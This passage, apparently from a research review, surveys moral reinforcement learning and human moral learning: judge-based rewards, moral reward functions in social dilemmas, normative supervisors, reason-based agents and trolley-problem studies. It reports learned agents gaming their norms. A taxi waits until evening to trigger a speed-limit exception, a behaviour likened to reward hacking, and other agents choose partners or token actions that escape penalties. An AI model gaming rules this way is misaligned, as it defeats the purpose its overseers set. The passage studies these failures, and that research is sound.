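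| | Supply | Affordability | Inclusiveness | Sustainability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Take all it needs** | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| **Cut consumption** | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

A user who has set every minimum to 0.6 faces a dilemma, because the first action fails on inclusiveness and the second fails on supply. If the user has instead set the minimum for inclusiveness to 0.3, there is no dilemma, and the learner takes all the energy it needs without asking the user.

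The thesis presents it as an advantage that the same situation can be a dilemma for one user and not for another. This makes sense for trade-offs that affect only the user, such as between comfort and cost. It is harder to defend when the neighbours are the ones harmed. Someone who cares little about fairness will seldom have to think about it, and the people who go cold have no say in the minimum that person sets.

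Asking people to choose an action is still better than asking them for weights. Few people could say whether inclusiveness should count for 0.2 or 0.3, and using weights means assuming that enough of one value can always make up for a lack of another. Because their choices can differ by context, the hospital's managers could also choose to buy energy in an emergency and leave the rule in place for ordinary days.

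The user may still make a choice with bad results, because the learner shows its estimates and amounts of energy but not what will happen to other people. The thesis suggests that learners could build a model of their environment and use it to show users the likely consequences of each option. A newer doctoral project in the same group, *Thesis of Timon Deschamps*, deals with the related problem that an agent may pursue the wrong objective because someone specified it badly or because the agent and its user have different information.

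### What the learner receives

Separating the judges from the learner makes moral rules easier to inspect and change. A regulator can read the judges' rules to see what the system rewards, and a designer can add a judge without rewriting the learner. People also often find it easier to say what was wrong with an action than to specify the right one in advance, and in this system they only have to judge.

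These advantages apply to the judges. The learner has only a table of estimates, which, like the coffee robot's, records no reasons. The judges' rules show what the learner should have learned, which may differ from what it did learn. Chaput and colleagues claim only that the *expected* behaviour is easier to understand, and they admit that they did not test this with users. In Alcaraz's description, the judges supervise the learner only while it learns, so afterwards no part of the running system represents a reason for what it does.

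A BDI agent that used Cointe and colleagues' process to choose its own actions could report that it gave to Paul because Paul was poor and because it ranks duty above desire. If it found out that Paul was rich, it would stop giving to him at once. The smart-grid learner, by contrast, would respond to such a change only if the change showed up in its 11 observations or, after more training, in its reward.

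Chaput and colleagues have several replies to objections of this kind. They define ethical behaviour as actions that people would consider moral given a set of values, so the learner does not need to understand the values to count as behaving ethically. This is consistent, but it means that their experiments concern compliance. (Whether a trained learner could act for moral reasons is a further question.)

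The thesis also proposes that the judges share their argument diagrams with the learner and report, along with the reward, which arguments each action triggered. The learner could then learn that taking too much energy triggers the argument "the neighbours went without". This would help it explain its choices and perhaps notice when a reason no longer applies. It would still need something to make those reasons influence its choices independently of the reward.

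One objection is that learning removes any guarantee of good behaviour. They answer that researchers have begun to apply formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, to reinforcement learners. The judges' explicit rules could supply the specification. But a proof would cover only what is in the rules, so it would not exclude a learner that gives away just one watt, since that learner complies with the rule about giving.

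The same problem affects the thesis's answer to the most general objection, that nobody can fully define a value such as human dignity in code. The answer is that designers can code the parts they can define, and that some dignity is better than none. This is plausible for an agent that only checks its actions against the rules. But a reinforcement learner looks for whatever earns the most reward, so it may sacrifice uncoded parts of dignity to score higher on the coded ones.

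## Moral principles as rewards and as limits on action

Instead of maintaining a set of judges, a designer can write a moral principle directly into the learner's reward, or leave the reward alone and block certain actions. The coffee robot could earn points for waiting its turn, or it could earn points only for getting coffee but be unable to push into a queue.

### Moral theories as reward functions

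Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, based rewards on three traditions in moral philosophy. Consequentialists judge an action by its results, deontologists by whether it obeys a rule or duty, and virtue ethicists by the character traits it expresses. All the agents are Q-learners, and they differ only in their reward for a round:

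- **Selfish:** its own payoff.
- **Utilitarian:** its own payoff plus the other player's.
- **Deontological:** −5 for defecting on a player who cooperated in the previous round, and otherwise 0.
- **Equality:** 1 − |own payoff − other's payoff| / (own payoff + other's payoff).
- **Kindness:** 5 for cooperating, 0 for defecting.
- **Mixed:** half the equality reward plus half the kindness reward, with kindness rescaled to a maximum of 1.

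In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. A player who defects on a cooperator gets 4, and the cooperator gets 1. One round therefore produces these rewards:

| | Both cooperate | Agent cooperates, other defects | Agent defects, other cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Selfish** | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| **Utilitarian** | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
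| **Deontological, if the other cooperated last round** | 0 | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| **Deontological, if the other defected last round** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Equality** | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| **Kindness** | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| **Mixed** | 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Utilitarian, kind and mixed agents get more reward by cooperating, whatever the other player does. An equality agent gets the most reward by matching the other player's action, and gets as much when both defect as when both cooperate. A deontological agent's reward favours cooperating with a cooperator, but is the same for either action against a defector.

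### Who exploits whom

Tennant and colleagues had every pair of agent types play 10,000 rounds, and repeated this 100 times. By the end, the selfish agent always defected. The utilitarian, deontological, kind and mixed agents always cooperated. They did well with each other, but the selfish agent exploited them in every run.

The equality agent protected itself by defecting on the selfish agent. But two equality agents also ended up defecting on each other in half the runs, and an equality agent exploited the other moral types in 15–20% of runs. The equality reward therefore produced less equality than rewards not based on equality, though with much longer training the equality agent slowly learned to cooperate.

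The deontological agent let the selfish agent exploit it, even though its norm allows it to defect on a defector. Its reward doesn't explain this, because it earns 0 whether or not it defects in that situation. The program probably breaks ties in favour of cooperating, and if so, an arbitrary programming choice left the agent open to exploitation.

Adding equality to kindness did not protect the mixed agent either. In a single round, the weight on equality must exceed 0.625 for defecting against a defector to give a higher reward than cooperating. In the experiments, only very high weights changed the agent's behaviour.

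The selfish agent was less harmful in two other games. It exploited the cooperative types in at most 57% of runs of the Volunteer's Dilemma, where mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players, and 43% of runs of the Stag Hunt, where cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator.

These experiments did not test whether the moral agents would resist selfish rewards. The kind agent's reward leaves out its game payoff, so it loses no reward when another player exploits it. The results show that learners cooperate when they are rewarded only for following a cooperative principle. Tennant and colleagues suggest mixing moral and selfish rewards as a next step.

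### Choosing partners

In *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) studied populations of 16 agents, in which each agent chose a partner after seeing everyone's last move. They left out the mixed agent and added four antisocial types, such as an aggressive agent that receives a reward of 5 for defecting. Each population had eight agents of one type and one of every other type.

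Cooperation reached about 70% where utilitarian or kind agents were in the majority, but only about 60% with a deontological majority. The deontological agents themselves cooperated almost all the time, but they chose partners who defected and exploited them.

The deontological agents chose defectors as partners because their only penalty was a loss of 5 points for defecting against a partner who had cooperated last time. All agents played at random in 5% of games, so a deontological agent that had learned to cooperate would still defect about once in 40 games. The safest policy was to play with defectors, since these random defections then went unpenalised. The deontological agents earned less from the game than any other type, and gave the aggressive agents especially high payoffs.

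Selfish agents mostly defected whoever was in the majority. They cooperated most among equality agents, at a rate of nearly 40%.

### Moral rewards for language models

The same three researchers then applied the method to language models in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2024). They fine-tuned a model on the Prisoner's Dilemma with utilitarian and deontological rewards instead of people's ratings of its answers. Moral training could undo a selfish strategy the model had learned earlier, and some of the moral strategies carried over to other simple games.

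The transfer is encouraging, but games with two players and two moves have a lot in common, so it is weak evidence about how the model would behave outside such games. The first result, that moral rewards can undo selfish training, also suggests a risk, because later training with selfish rewards could probably reverse the moral training.

### Supervisors that remove options

A *normative supervisor* leaves the learner's reward as it is and checks possible actions against formal norms. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, credits this line of research mainly to Neufeld and colleagues. A supervisor of this kind works as follows:

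1. It describes the situation with labels, such as "has an item" and "has not paid".
2. It applies *constitutive norms*, which say what counts as what. Leaving a shop with an unpaid item counts as stealing.
3. It applies *regulative norms*, which say what is obligatory, forbidden or permitted. Stealing is forbidden.
4. It passes the legal actions to the learner, which picks the one with the highest expected reward.

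Alcaraz points out two weaknesses. The supervisor checks one step at a time, so it may allow an action that is legal now but makes a violation unavoidable later. And if no action is legal, the learner has to choose an illegal one without having learned which violations each would lead to.

### Learning reasons from corrections

Someone has to write a supervisor's norms in advance. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) presents an agent that instead learns its norms from a *moral judge*. This judge tells the agent what it should have done and why, whereas the judges in the smart grid returned a number.

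In their example, a robot delivers packages across a narrow bridge. People wander about and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown unless the robot pulls them out. If the robot runs into someone on the bridge, it knocks them into the water. It has learned two rules: wait if someone is on the bridge, and rescue anyone who is drowning.

Now suppose someone is drowning and another person is standing on the bridge, blocking the way:

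1. Both rules apply, so the robot has a reason to wait and a reason to rescue.
2. It looks for a next step compatible with both. A rescue has to start with a move down onto the bridge, and waiting rules that out, so it records that it cannot do both.
3. It works out which sets of obligations are consistent. Since it has not ranked the rules, there are two: wait, or rescue. It picks one at random, say waiting.
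4. It blocks the move down. The learner can still go left, right or up, stand still, or try to pull someone out.
5. The judge objects that the robot should have rescued the person because they were drowning.
6. The robot already has this rule, so it only has to rank it above the one it followed. Next time, it goes to the rescue.

If the robot had never learned the rescue rule, the same correction would have added it.

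The learning procedure has a flaw that Baum and colleagues do not discuss. When the judge corrects the robot, the rule the judge cites moves above every rule the robot was following at the time, even those that did not conflict with it. Suppose the robot tramples a flower bed on its way to a rescue when another route was just as quick, and the judge tells it to keep off the flowers. The robot will then rank protecting flowers above rescuing people, and will let the next person drown if the only way to reach them crosses a flower bed. The judge could correct this too, but the robot would then have each rule ranked above the other, because the procedure never deletes an old ranking. Baum and colleagues leave inconsistent feedback to future work.

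The ranking of the two rules also stays the same whatever the circumstances. Yet Dargasz notes that people's intuitions about the bridge may depend on how likely the robot is to push someone off, how badly they would be hurt, and whether a rescue could still succeed after a short wait.

The 2024 paper did not test the design. Dargasz built a prototype in 2025, along with simulated bridge worlds for training and testing it. In early tests, the agent learned its reasons from feedback and acted on the obligations it derived from them. But the judge was a program with hand-written rules, so these tests show only that the agent can recover reasons somebody has already formalised. Learning from people, who may disagree or explain themselves badly, would be harder.

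Dargasz argues that reasons are a better foundation than rewards or fixed rules, because rewards commit a designer to consequentialism and rules to deontology. The claim about rewards is too strong, since the kindness reward depends only on what the agent does, whatever the results. However, an agent that maximises total reward would still be unkind once to be kind twice later, which a strict deontologist would reject. The claim about rules also applies to Dargasz's own agent, which derives obligations from ranked rules and differs from a normative supervisor mainly in how it gets those rules.

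### A taxi with two sets of values

Alcaraz's 2026 thesis uses a method that falls between treating moral principles as rewards and treating them as limits. Following a later design by Neufeld, the agent keeps one table that estimates future reward and another that estimates future violations. It first selects the actions with the fewest expected violations, then takes the one among these with the highest expected reward. Because the second table covers future violations, the agent can avoid a legal action that would lead to a violation later.

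In one example, a taxi sees a customer on a road where stopping is forbidden because there is a parking spot nearby. The speed limit is 50 km/h:

| | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| **Stop on the road** | 100 | 1 |
| **Drive on at 30 km/h** | 40 | 0 |
| **Drive on at 50 km/h** | 60 | 0 |
| **Drive on at 70 km/h** | 80 | 1 |

The taxi drives on at 50 km/h. With a single reward and a penalty for each violation, it would drive on only if the penalty exceeded 40 points. If a richer customer raised the reward for stopping to 1,000, the penalty would have to exceed 940, whereas the taxi with two tables would still obey. A designer who finds this too strict can set a tolerance, so that the agent accepts a small risk of violation for a better reward.

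Programs that represent different stakeholders exchange arguments to decide whether a norm applies. The taxi company's program might produce the argument that taxis may stop on the road to pick people up, and the police's program might produce the counterargument that this exception does not apply when there is parking nearby.

Alcaraz tested the design with a simulated taxi on a 10 × 10 grid, with norms against speeding, driving on the pavement and stopping on the road. After two million training steps, the taxi broke no norms and earned 77 points, out of a maximum of 79 possible without a violation. When a shortcut crossed one pavement tile, an agent that tolerated one violation took it, but the strict agent did not.

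The thesis also presents an algorithm that learns exceptions from examples, so that nobody has to write them all by hand. It averaged 91.5% accuracy on six ordinary classification tasks, such as medical diagnosis. But Alcaraz tested each component separately, and the taxi's norms and exceptions were hand-written.

### Exploiting exceptions

In another version of the taxi world, time carried no penalty until the taxi had picked up a passenger. Taxis carrying a passenger in the evening counted as late, which could exempt them from the speed limit. The agent learned to wait until evening to collect its passenger so that it could drive fast.

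Alcaraz calls this *norm avoidance*, in which an agent brings about an exception to a norm and then does what the norm would otherwise forbid. People do this too. For example, some adopted dogs during the COVID-19 lockdowns partly because dog owners could go outside. Norm avoidance resembles reward hacking, except that the agent exploits a gap in the norms instead of the reward. The deontological agents that chose defectors as partners similarly arranged their circumstances so that their norm would not apply.

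Alcaraz remedies this by giving the agent more tables that track whether it caused an exception itself and then took advantage of it. The agent treats doing so as almost as bad as a violation. In the fullest version, it may still use an exception that arose while it was pursuing another legitimate goal. For example, a tram that stays longer at a busy stop to serve more passengers might speed up afterwards if it has no other way to make up the time.

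An agent that only maximised reward behaved as Alcaraz wanted in one of six test cases. The simplest remedy succeeded in four and the most complete in all six. But Alcaraz built these cases by hand to illustrate the definition of norm avoidance, and each has only a few states and no randomness. The results show that the method implements the definition, though not whether it would stop the taxi from waiting for the evening.

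### Conflicts, changes and explanations

A reward-driven agent settles conflicts between principles by adding up rewards and penalties. This always produces an answer, but the designer may not know in advance what it will be. In Dargasz's example, a reward-driven robot pushes one person off the bridge to save several others if the rewards for the rescues outweigh the penalty for the push. A reason-based agent follows a ranking that people can read, and chooses at random where it has none. The basic version of Alcaraz's taxi counts all violations equally, so it would run someone over to avoid committing two parking offences. Alcaraz suggests weighting or ranking the norms to prevent this.

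When a norm changes, an agent trained on a moral reward needs a new reward formula and more training. The reason-based agent can change its ranking after a single correction, although a new duty may require skills it has not learned. Alcaraz's taxi trained with random interventions that cancelled the exception to the speed limit, so a person can cancel the exception later without retraining the taxi, but cannot add an entirely new norm this way.

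The reason-based agent's actions are also the easiest to explain. It can report that it went onto the bridge because someone was drowning and that it ranks rescuing above waiting. A kind agent could only report its estimates. Alcaraz recommends removing the stakeholders' programs after training to protect their private information, and reconnecting them after an accident. Investigators could then establish which norms had applied, but would still have to infer why the taxi acted as it did.

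### A new end or fewer options

A moral reward comes closer to internalisation than a limit on actions does, because it changes what the agent pursues. The kind agent kept cooperating without fines, even while the selfish agent exploited it. When a supervisor limits a delivery robot's actions, the robot is still rewarded only for delivering packages quickly. Without the supervisor, it would push people off the bridge once it learned that this saved time.

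But the kind agent doesn't believe that anyone requires it to cooperate, so it would keep cooperating even if its whole group abandoned the norm. In Andrighetto and colleagues' terms, it has an ordinary goal rather than a normative one. The reason-based agent's rules work much like normative beliefs, and it stops complying when it drops a rule, but the rules block actions without giving it a new goal.

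The actual designs blur this contrast. A duty to rescue does more than limit how the agent makes deliveries, and Dargasz proposes training the agent separately to carry out such duties, which would give it a second end that its reasons can activate. Alcaraz's taxi also has a new end, since it puts avoiding violations above any fare. However, it learns about violations from a signal sent by its supervisor. If the signal stopped while the taxi went on learning, its estimates of future violations would fall towards zero and it would start speeding, like the Q-learner whose fines had ended.

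Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents come close to having both the belief and the goal, because they lose reward for breaking a norm only if they believe in it. Such an agent might still look for exceptions, because it would value compliance without valuing the norm's purpose. If a speed limit applied only until evening, the agent might wait until then to speed, which a driver who cared about road safety would not do.

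## How well the models match human moral judgment

People also learn from reward and punishment. According to one theory, this explains why they respond differently to two versions of the trolley problem. In both, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone intervenes. In the *switch* version, a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the *footbridge* version, the only way to stop it is to push a heavy man off a bridge into its path. Each act kills one person to save five, but most people say flipping the switch is permissible, while about 90% say pushing the man is wrong.

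### Valuing actions and valuing outcomes

Psychologists used to explain the difference as a conflict between emotion and reason. In 2013, Fiery Cushman proposed that the conflict is between the values people attach to actions and those they attach to outcomes.

Ayars (2016), in *Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?*, sets out the theory before criticising it. A model-based learner compares outcomes, so it favours both flipping the switch and pushing the man, because one death is better than five. A model-free learner relies on how similar actions turned out in the past. Most shoves that people have given or seen led to crying or a scolding, so pushing has a low value, while flipping a switch has no such history. The two kinds of learning therefore conflict only in the footbridge case.

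Model-free values can also attach to abstract actions such as "harm a person". The footbridge plan works only if the trolley hits the man, so whoever pushes him has to adopt harming him as a subgoal. In the switch case, the subgoal is to divert the trolley, and the death is a side effect. Cushman argued that setting out to harm people usually turns out badly, whereas setting out to divert a threat does not.

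Some evidence suggests that people dislike certain actions whatever the result. In one experiment, participants smacked a baby doll against a table and pointed a fake gun at the experimenter. Their blood vessels narrowed, a sign of aversion, even though they knew the acts were harmless. The narrowing was greater than when they only watched. In another study, people who disliked harmless imitations of violence, such as stabbing an actor with a stage knife, were more likely to reject sacrificing one person to save others. Dislike of injuries, such as a football player's broken leg, did not predict whether people rejected the sacrifice.

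### Why aversion may not be enough

People find many things aversive without thinking them wrong. Ayars imagines Sam, who is in his favourite café when an armed robber walks in. Sam may dread cafés from then on, but he will not disapprove of people who go to them. The participants who pointed fake guns presumably did not think they were doing wrong either. Ayars concludes that condemning an act takes more than a low stored value. It probably also takes recognising that the act breaks a moral rule.

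This seems right, and it also applies to artificial learners. The low value a coffee robot assigns to pushing in is not a moral judgment, just as Sam's dread of cafés is not. Aversion could still contribute to moral judgment, for instance by making some rules feel more serious than others. But a learner that also represents rules has something like the normative beliefs of a BDI agent, and Cushman's theory was attractive because it didn't need such beliefs.

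Ayars also doubts that people's past experiences affect their moral judgments in the way the theory predicts. Boys use and watch more violence than girls, but a study of 8,778 people found that men and women differed only slightly in their judgments of footbridge-style dilemmas. Judgments hardly vary with culture or education, and children as young as three condemn pushing the man off the footbridge.

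However, a model-free learner might show the same uniformity, because its estimate depends on how badly an action turns out on average rather than how often it has happened. With a learning rate of 0.1, twenty equally bad experiences bring the estimate 88% of the way to its final value, so a child who has seen 20 shoves should feel much the same about pushing as one who has seen 200. A better test would compare people for whom pushing had different results, such as children whose shoves usually got them the toy.

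It is harder for Cushman's theory to explain why people condemn pushing the man with a long pole as much as pushing him by hand, since hardly anyone has a history of hurting people with poles. Cushman could reply that people are averse to harming someone by any method, but the bystander at the switch also knows that someone will die. The theory can explain why people judge the bystander less harshly only if intended harm has led to worse outcomes in people's past experience than harm they foresaw but did not intend.

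Ayars sees little reason to think that reinforcement learning would make people more averse to intended harm than to harm they foresee as a side effect. The victim suffers as much in both cases, and adults scold a child who grabs a toy knowing that it will knock everything else off the shelf. Model-free learning might instead attach values only to goals and ignore side effects, but Ayars finds no experiment that tests the two separately. This gap matters a great deal, because using physical force makes no difference to people's trolley judgments unless the agent intends the harm.

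### When to trust a learned intuition

Greene (2017), in *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, largely accepts that people learn these intuitions and asks when they should trust them. He argues that people should trust an intuition only if the cases they learned it from resemble the one they now face and the feedback reflects values they hold. Everyday dealings with friends and colleagues usually meet both conditions. In public controversies the feedback is the problem, because each side grew up with praise and blame from its own group. The footbridge dilemma differs from the cases people learned from, since pushing someone off a bridge nearly always does more harm than good and philosophers invented a case where it does not.

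Thinking for longer may not correct a bad moral intuition. People can overrule their horror at pushing the man off the footbridge, but they cannot stop feeling it. If a bad intuition is strong enough, people will still reach a bad answer after weighing it carefully against everything else.

Greene concludes that people, including philosophers, trust their moral intuitions far too much. In the footbridge case, this conclusion also assumes that the number of lives saved is what matters. Someone who thinks it is wrong to use a person to stop the trolley can accept Greene's whole account of where that intuition came from and still think the intuition is correct.

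The two conditions, representative cases and good feedback, are useful even without that premise, and they apply to machines. A Q-learner lacks representative cases if its training never included a police officer at a red light. The smart-grid judges gave bad feedback when they rewarded a gift of one watt.

### Learning from how moral choices turn out

The evidence discussed so far does not show anyone learning. *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* (Maier, Cheung and Lieder, 2025) reports four experiments with 2,328 people in total. In each of 13 realistic dilemmas, participants chose between an option supported by a moral rule and one supported by cost-benefit reasoning, then read what happened.

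For some participants, the cost-benefit option always turned out well and the rule option badly. For the rest it was the other way round. Taking action sometimes meant following the rule and sometimes meant breaking it, so participants could not succeed by learning simply to act or to do nothing. In the first experiment, the share who chose the cost-benefit option changed as follows:

| | First dilemma | Last dilemma |
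|---|---|---|
| **Cost-benefit option always turns out well** | 51.8% | 68.2% |
| **Rule option always turns out well** | 55.7% | 44.3% |

Maier and colleagues studied whether people attribute the outcome of a moral decision to the action they took or to the way they chose it. Someone whose white lie to spare a friend's feelings ends badly might learn not to lie. Or they might learn to distrust cost-benefit reasoning in general, and so follow the rules even in a dilemma that doesn't involve lying. The researchers call this second kind of learning *metacognitive* because it concerns ways of deciding. They modelled it with a Q-learner that has two values, one for following rules and one for weighing costs and benefits, and with a model-based learner that estimates how likely each strategy is to end well.

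Many participants learned in the metacognitive way. What they learned carried over to decisions about donating real money and to a separate experiment that they believed other researchers were running, so they were probably not just giving the experimenters what they wanted. An earlier version of the work, *Learning from Consequences Shapes Reliance on Moral Rules vs. Cost-Benefit Reasoning* (Maier, Cheung and colleagues, 2023), found that this learning also shifted people's answers to a questionnaire on utilitarian attitudes.

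The effect has limits, since 44.3% of one group still chose the cost-benefit option in the last dilemma, although it had failed every time anyone tried it. The reward in these models is the participant's own view of how right or wrong the decision was, so the theory explains how people come to rely on one way of deciding but assumes they can already make moral judgments. In the smart grid, by contrast, separate judges evaluated the learners' decisions.

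People may hold new moral rules less firmly than old ones. In *Moral decision-making ‘on the fly’* (2025), participants learned new moral rules and applied them in tasks without feedback, but they chose to maximise utility when a rule conflicted with doing so.

People's moral learning also depends on which effects of their actions they notice. *Learning How to Make Moral Decisions* (UCI School of Social Sciences, 2026), the announcement of a talk by Lieder, reports that people who attend to how their past actions affected distant others give such people more weight later, while those who attend mainly to their own group become more tribal. A Q-learner cannot choose which effects to learn from, because its designer decides what enters the reward.

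The simplest learners also seem to store too little information. Neuroscience News' *Juggling Morality While We Learn* covers an experiment in which people learned to choose between money for themselves and electric shocks for someone else. A model that tracked the expected money and the expected shocks separately described their choices better than one that kept a single combined value of past results, as a Q-table does. People who track the two separately can change how much they care about one without relearning what each choice leads to.

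### The two-step task

Maier and colleagues' dilemmas could not cleanly separate model-free from model-based learning, so Tahmasebi, Maier and colleagues (2025) adapted a standard psychological test to do this in *Disentangling Model-Based and Model-Free Moral Learning*. In earlier moral versions of the test, people chose between arbitrary symbols that led to a shock or a loud noise for someone else. Tahmasebi and colleagues replaced the symbols with a dilemma.

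Each of 130 participants played a railway employee who had to direct a runaway wagon 125 times. One track leads to a city's reservoir. If the wagon explodes there, about 100 people fall ill and about two of them die. The other track is closed, and a colleague working on it may not get out of the way. Cost-benefit reasoning favours the closed track, because at most one person dies there, but moral rules to obey closure signs, protect colleagues and not kill favour the reservoir.

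In 30% of trials, a computer error sends the wagon down the track that the participant did not choose. Suppose it then causes no harm. A model-free learner repeats its choice, because the choice led to a good result. A model-based learner realises that the other track was the safe one and becomes more likely to switch. Participants repeated their previous choice at the following rates:

| | After a good outcome | After a bad outcome |
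|---|---|---|
| **The wagon went where they sent it** | 90.2% | 87.0% |
| **A computer error diverted it** | 88.6% | 88.7% |

Model-free learning alone would produce the same gap in both rows, and model-based learning alone would reverse the gap after an error. The results fall in between, which suggests that people use both kinds of learning.

Tahmasebi and colleagues then fitted a model that mixes the two. Suppose a participant starts with all values at 0 and has a learning rate of 0.5. She sends the wagon towards her colleague, an error diverts it to the reservoir, and it stays intact, for a reward of 1:

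1. The model-free value of her strategy, cost-benefit reasoning, rises to 0.5. The value of following rules stays at 0.
2. The model-based part raises the value of the reservoir track to 0.5. Aiming at her colleague leads there 30% of the time, so cost-benefit reasoning is worth 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. Aiming at the reservoir leads there 70% of the time, so following rules is worth 0.35.
3. She combines the two with a weight w on the model-based values. At the participants' average of 0.45, cost-benefit reasoning is worth 0.45 × 0.15 + 0.55 × 0.5 ≈ 0.34 and following rules 0.45 × 0.35 ≈ 0.16.

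She will probably repeat her choice. She would lean towards switching only if her weight w were above 0.71, and only 10% of participants had a weight above 0.75.

The individual weights may be unreliable. The largest gap in the table is about three percentage points, so most people hardly responded to outcomes. The model starts by treating every weight from 0 to 1 as equally likely, so a participant whose choices reveal little will end up with a weight near the middle. This could make nearly everyone appear to mix the two kinds of learning. The researchers were able to recover known weights from simulated choices, but this may not hold for people who barely learned. Tahmasebi and colleagues acknowledge that participants, who saw only one dilemma, may have learned about tracks rather than moral strategies.

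The design nevertheless complicates Cushman's theory, which links model-free learning to refusing harmful acts and model-based learning to comparing how many lives each option saves. In this task, a model-free learner can come to rely on cost-benefit reasoning if that reasoning has led to good outcomes.

### Getting rules out of rewards

If learning from reward can lead people to cost-benefit reasoning, it might also lead a machine to something like a rule. Shiravand and André (2024), in *Human-Like Moral Decisions by Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tried to show this with a game about property. One player, the producer, decides whether to make something. The other, the scrounger, decides whether to take it. The following payoffs are illustrative but fit their description:

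| | Producer | Scrounger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing produced** | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **Produced and left alone** | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| **Produced and taken** | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Taking the goods creates the largest total, so a scrounger that cares about the total should take them. Leaving them alone looks like respect for property, even where it does less good.

Two Q-learners swapped the roles of producer and scrounger at random. When both were selfish, they stopped producing. When both counted the total payoff as their own, the producer produced and the scrounger took. Respect for property became the main outcome when the producer was selfish, the scrounger counted the total payoff as its own, and the agents gave their past moves as scrounger some credit for later payoffs, but production stopped without that credit.

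The outcome that Shiravand and André describe as apparently non-consequentialist still depends on consequences. A selfish producer gives up if others take its goods. A scrounger that can connect its past moves with later payoffs learns that leaving the goods alone keeps production going, for a total payoff of 3 instead of 2. It leaves them alone for that reason, much as a player in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates to keep its partner cooperating. By contrast, a person who believes in property rights would not steal even from someone they would never meet again.

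In a second study, selfish agents learned the value of whole strategies, such as "produce, and take what others produce". Each agent credited a result to both its own move and the other player's. Since an agent is the producer half the time, producing and taking is worth 2 per round on average, producing and leaving 1.5, and not producing 1. Selfish agents therefore settled on whatever was best for the group. This resembles judging an action by what would happen if everyone did it, but the designers built that way of judging into the learning rule.

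*Resource-rational contractualism* takes a similar view of people. In this theory, morality guides people towards agreements that benefit everyone, but negotiating every encounter would take too long, so people use shortcuts to reach what they would have agreed. Reasoning about consequences is one such shortcut, and refusing certain kinds of act is another. Shiravand and André's agents might illustrate the idea but, despite their paper's title, the two researchers did not compare the agents with human players.

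### Representing means and people

A model can avoid Ayars's problem about side effects by explicitly representing which things are means to which ends. *A Model of Empathy to Shape Trolley Problem Moral Judgements* (Wilson and Scheutz, 2015) does this by describing each option as a series of states, each containing facts such as "the trolley is moving" or "one person is dead". Every fact has a utility. If a fact is a means to the goal, the model multiplies its utility by a number greater than 1. For example, if pushing someone has a utility of −2 and the multiplier is 3, pushing the man off the footbridge counts as −6. The option with the higher total is more permissible.

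Wilson and Scheutz compared the totals with permissibility ratings that people had given six trolley scenarios in John Mikhail's research. The match was best, with a correlation of 0.949, when the model used both the multiplier and different utilities for different facts. Because there were only six scenarios, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.6 to 0.99. The researchers also ranked the utilities by intuition and marked by hand which facts were means. The distinction between means and side effects can account for the ratings, but the model does not explain how anyone learns it.

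Wilson and Scheutz then added empathy to the model, so that a death counts for more if the victim is a relative or a two-year-old. The results correlated at 0.85 with how often people said they would flip the switch in scenarios that varied the age and kinship of the person on the side track. But Wilson and Scheutz singled out two-year-olds because the data showed the biggest difference for them, so the model was partly fitted to the results it is supposed to explain.

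*Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) models how people come to value relatives above strangers. An agent's utility in the model includes other people's welfare, weighted according to six principles: self, kin, in-group, all people, direct reciprocity (people who have a cooperative relationship with the agent) and indirect reciprocity (members of a wider cooperative community). The weight given to each person is the sum of the weights of the principles that apply to them, plus any personal attachment.

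Suppose a woman gives her own welfare a weight of 0.4, her kin's 0.3, her group's 0.2 and all people's 0.1. Her brother belongs to the last three categories, so his welfare has a total weight of 0.6, while an outsider's has 0.1. She would save her brother over five outsiders, whose combined weight is 0.5, but she would save seven outsiders over him, because their combined weight is 0.7.

A child who watches her choose can use Bayesian inference to estimate her weights, much as Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's newcomer infers a norm from seeing that nobody takes an apple. Inferring a few general weights is easier than learning how she values each person, and the weights also apply to people the child has never met. The child also assumes that members of a group have similar weights, so watching one member helps the child learn about the others.

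The child then adjusts its own weights in two ways:

- **External alignment** moves them towards the weights of people the child values.
- **Internal alignment** makes them fit the child's own attachments. If it grows fond of one outsider, its principles no longer explain its feelings, so it may put more weight on all people, which benefits every other outsider too.

External alignment alone would only average the values already present in a society. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that internal alignment helps explain faster changes, such as the recent shift in attitudes to same-sex marriage.

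This model comes closer to norm internalisation than most of the learners in earlier sections, because what the child adopts becomes part of what it wants. But its weighted sum of welfare treats the switch and footbridge cases alike, and it has no obvious place for a rule that forbids lying even when a lie would help everyone. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested it only in a simulated society of 20 agents. The learner soon inferred the values of its own kin and group, which it saw most often, but stayed uncertain about those of outsiders.

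### Beliefs from inference, values from reward

Those models don't explain how a brain might combine inference with learning from reward. Colombo (2013), in *Two Neurocomputational Building Blocks of Social Norm Compliance*, proposes that Bayesian systems infer what kind of social situation someone is in, while reinforcement learning systems assign values to the actions available there. This resembles a BDI agent's separation of beliefs from desires. Both kinds of system learn by reducing the gap between what they predict and what happens.

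Colombo's example is a visitor who keeps eating at the same restaurant abroad and does not know the local rule about tipping:

1. **Recognising the situation.** From sights and sounds, the visitor infers that this is a restaurant and that the person approaching is a waitress. If the inference predicts the wrong sights and sounds, the brain corrects it.
2. **Learning what leads to what.** The visitor gives a 40% chance to getting good service at the left-hand table, sits there and gets it. The error is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. With a learning rate of 0.5, the estimate rises to 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7.
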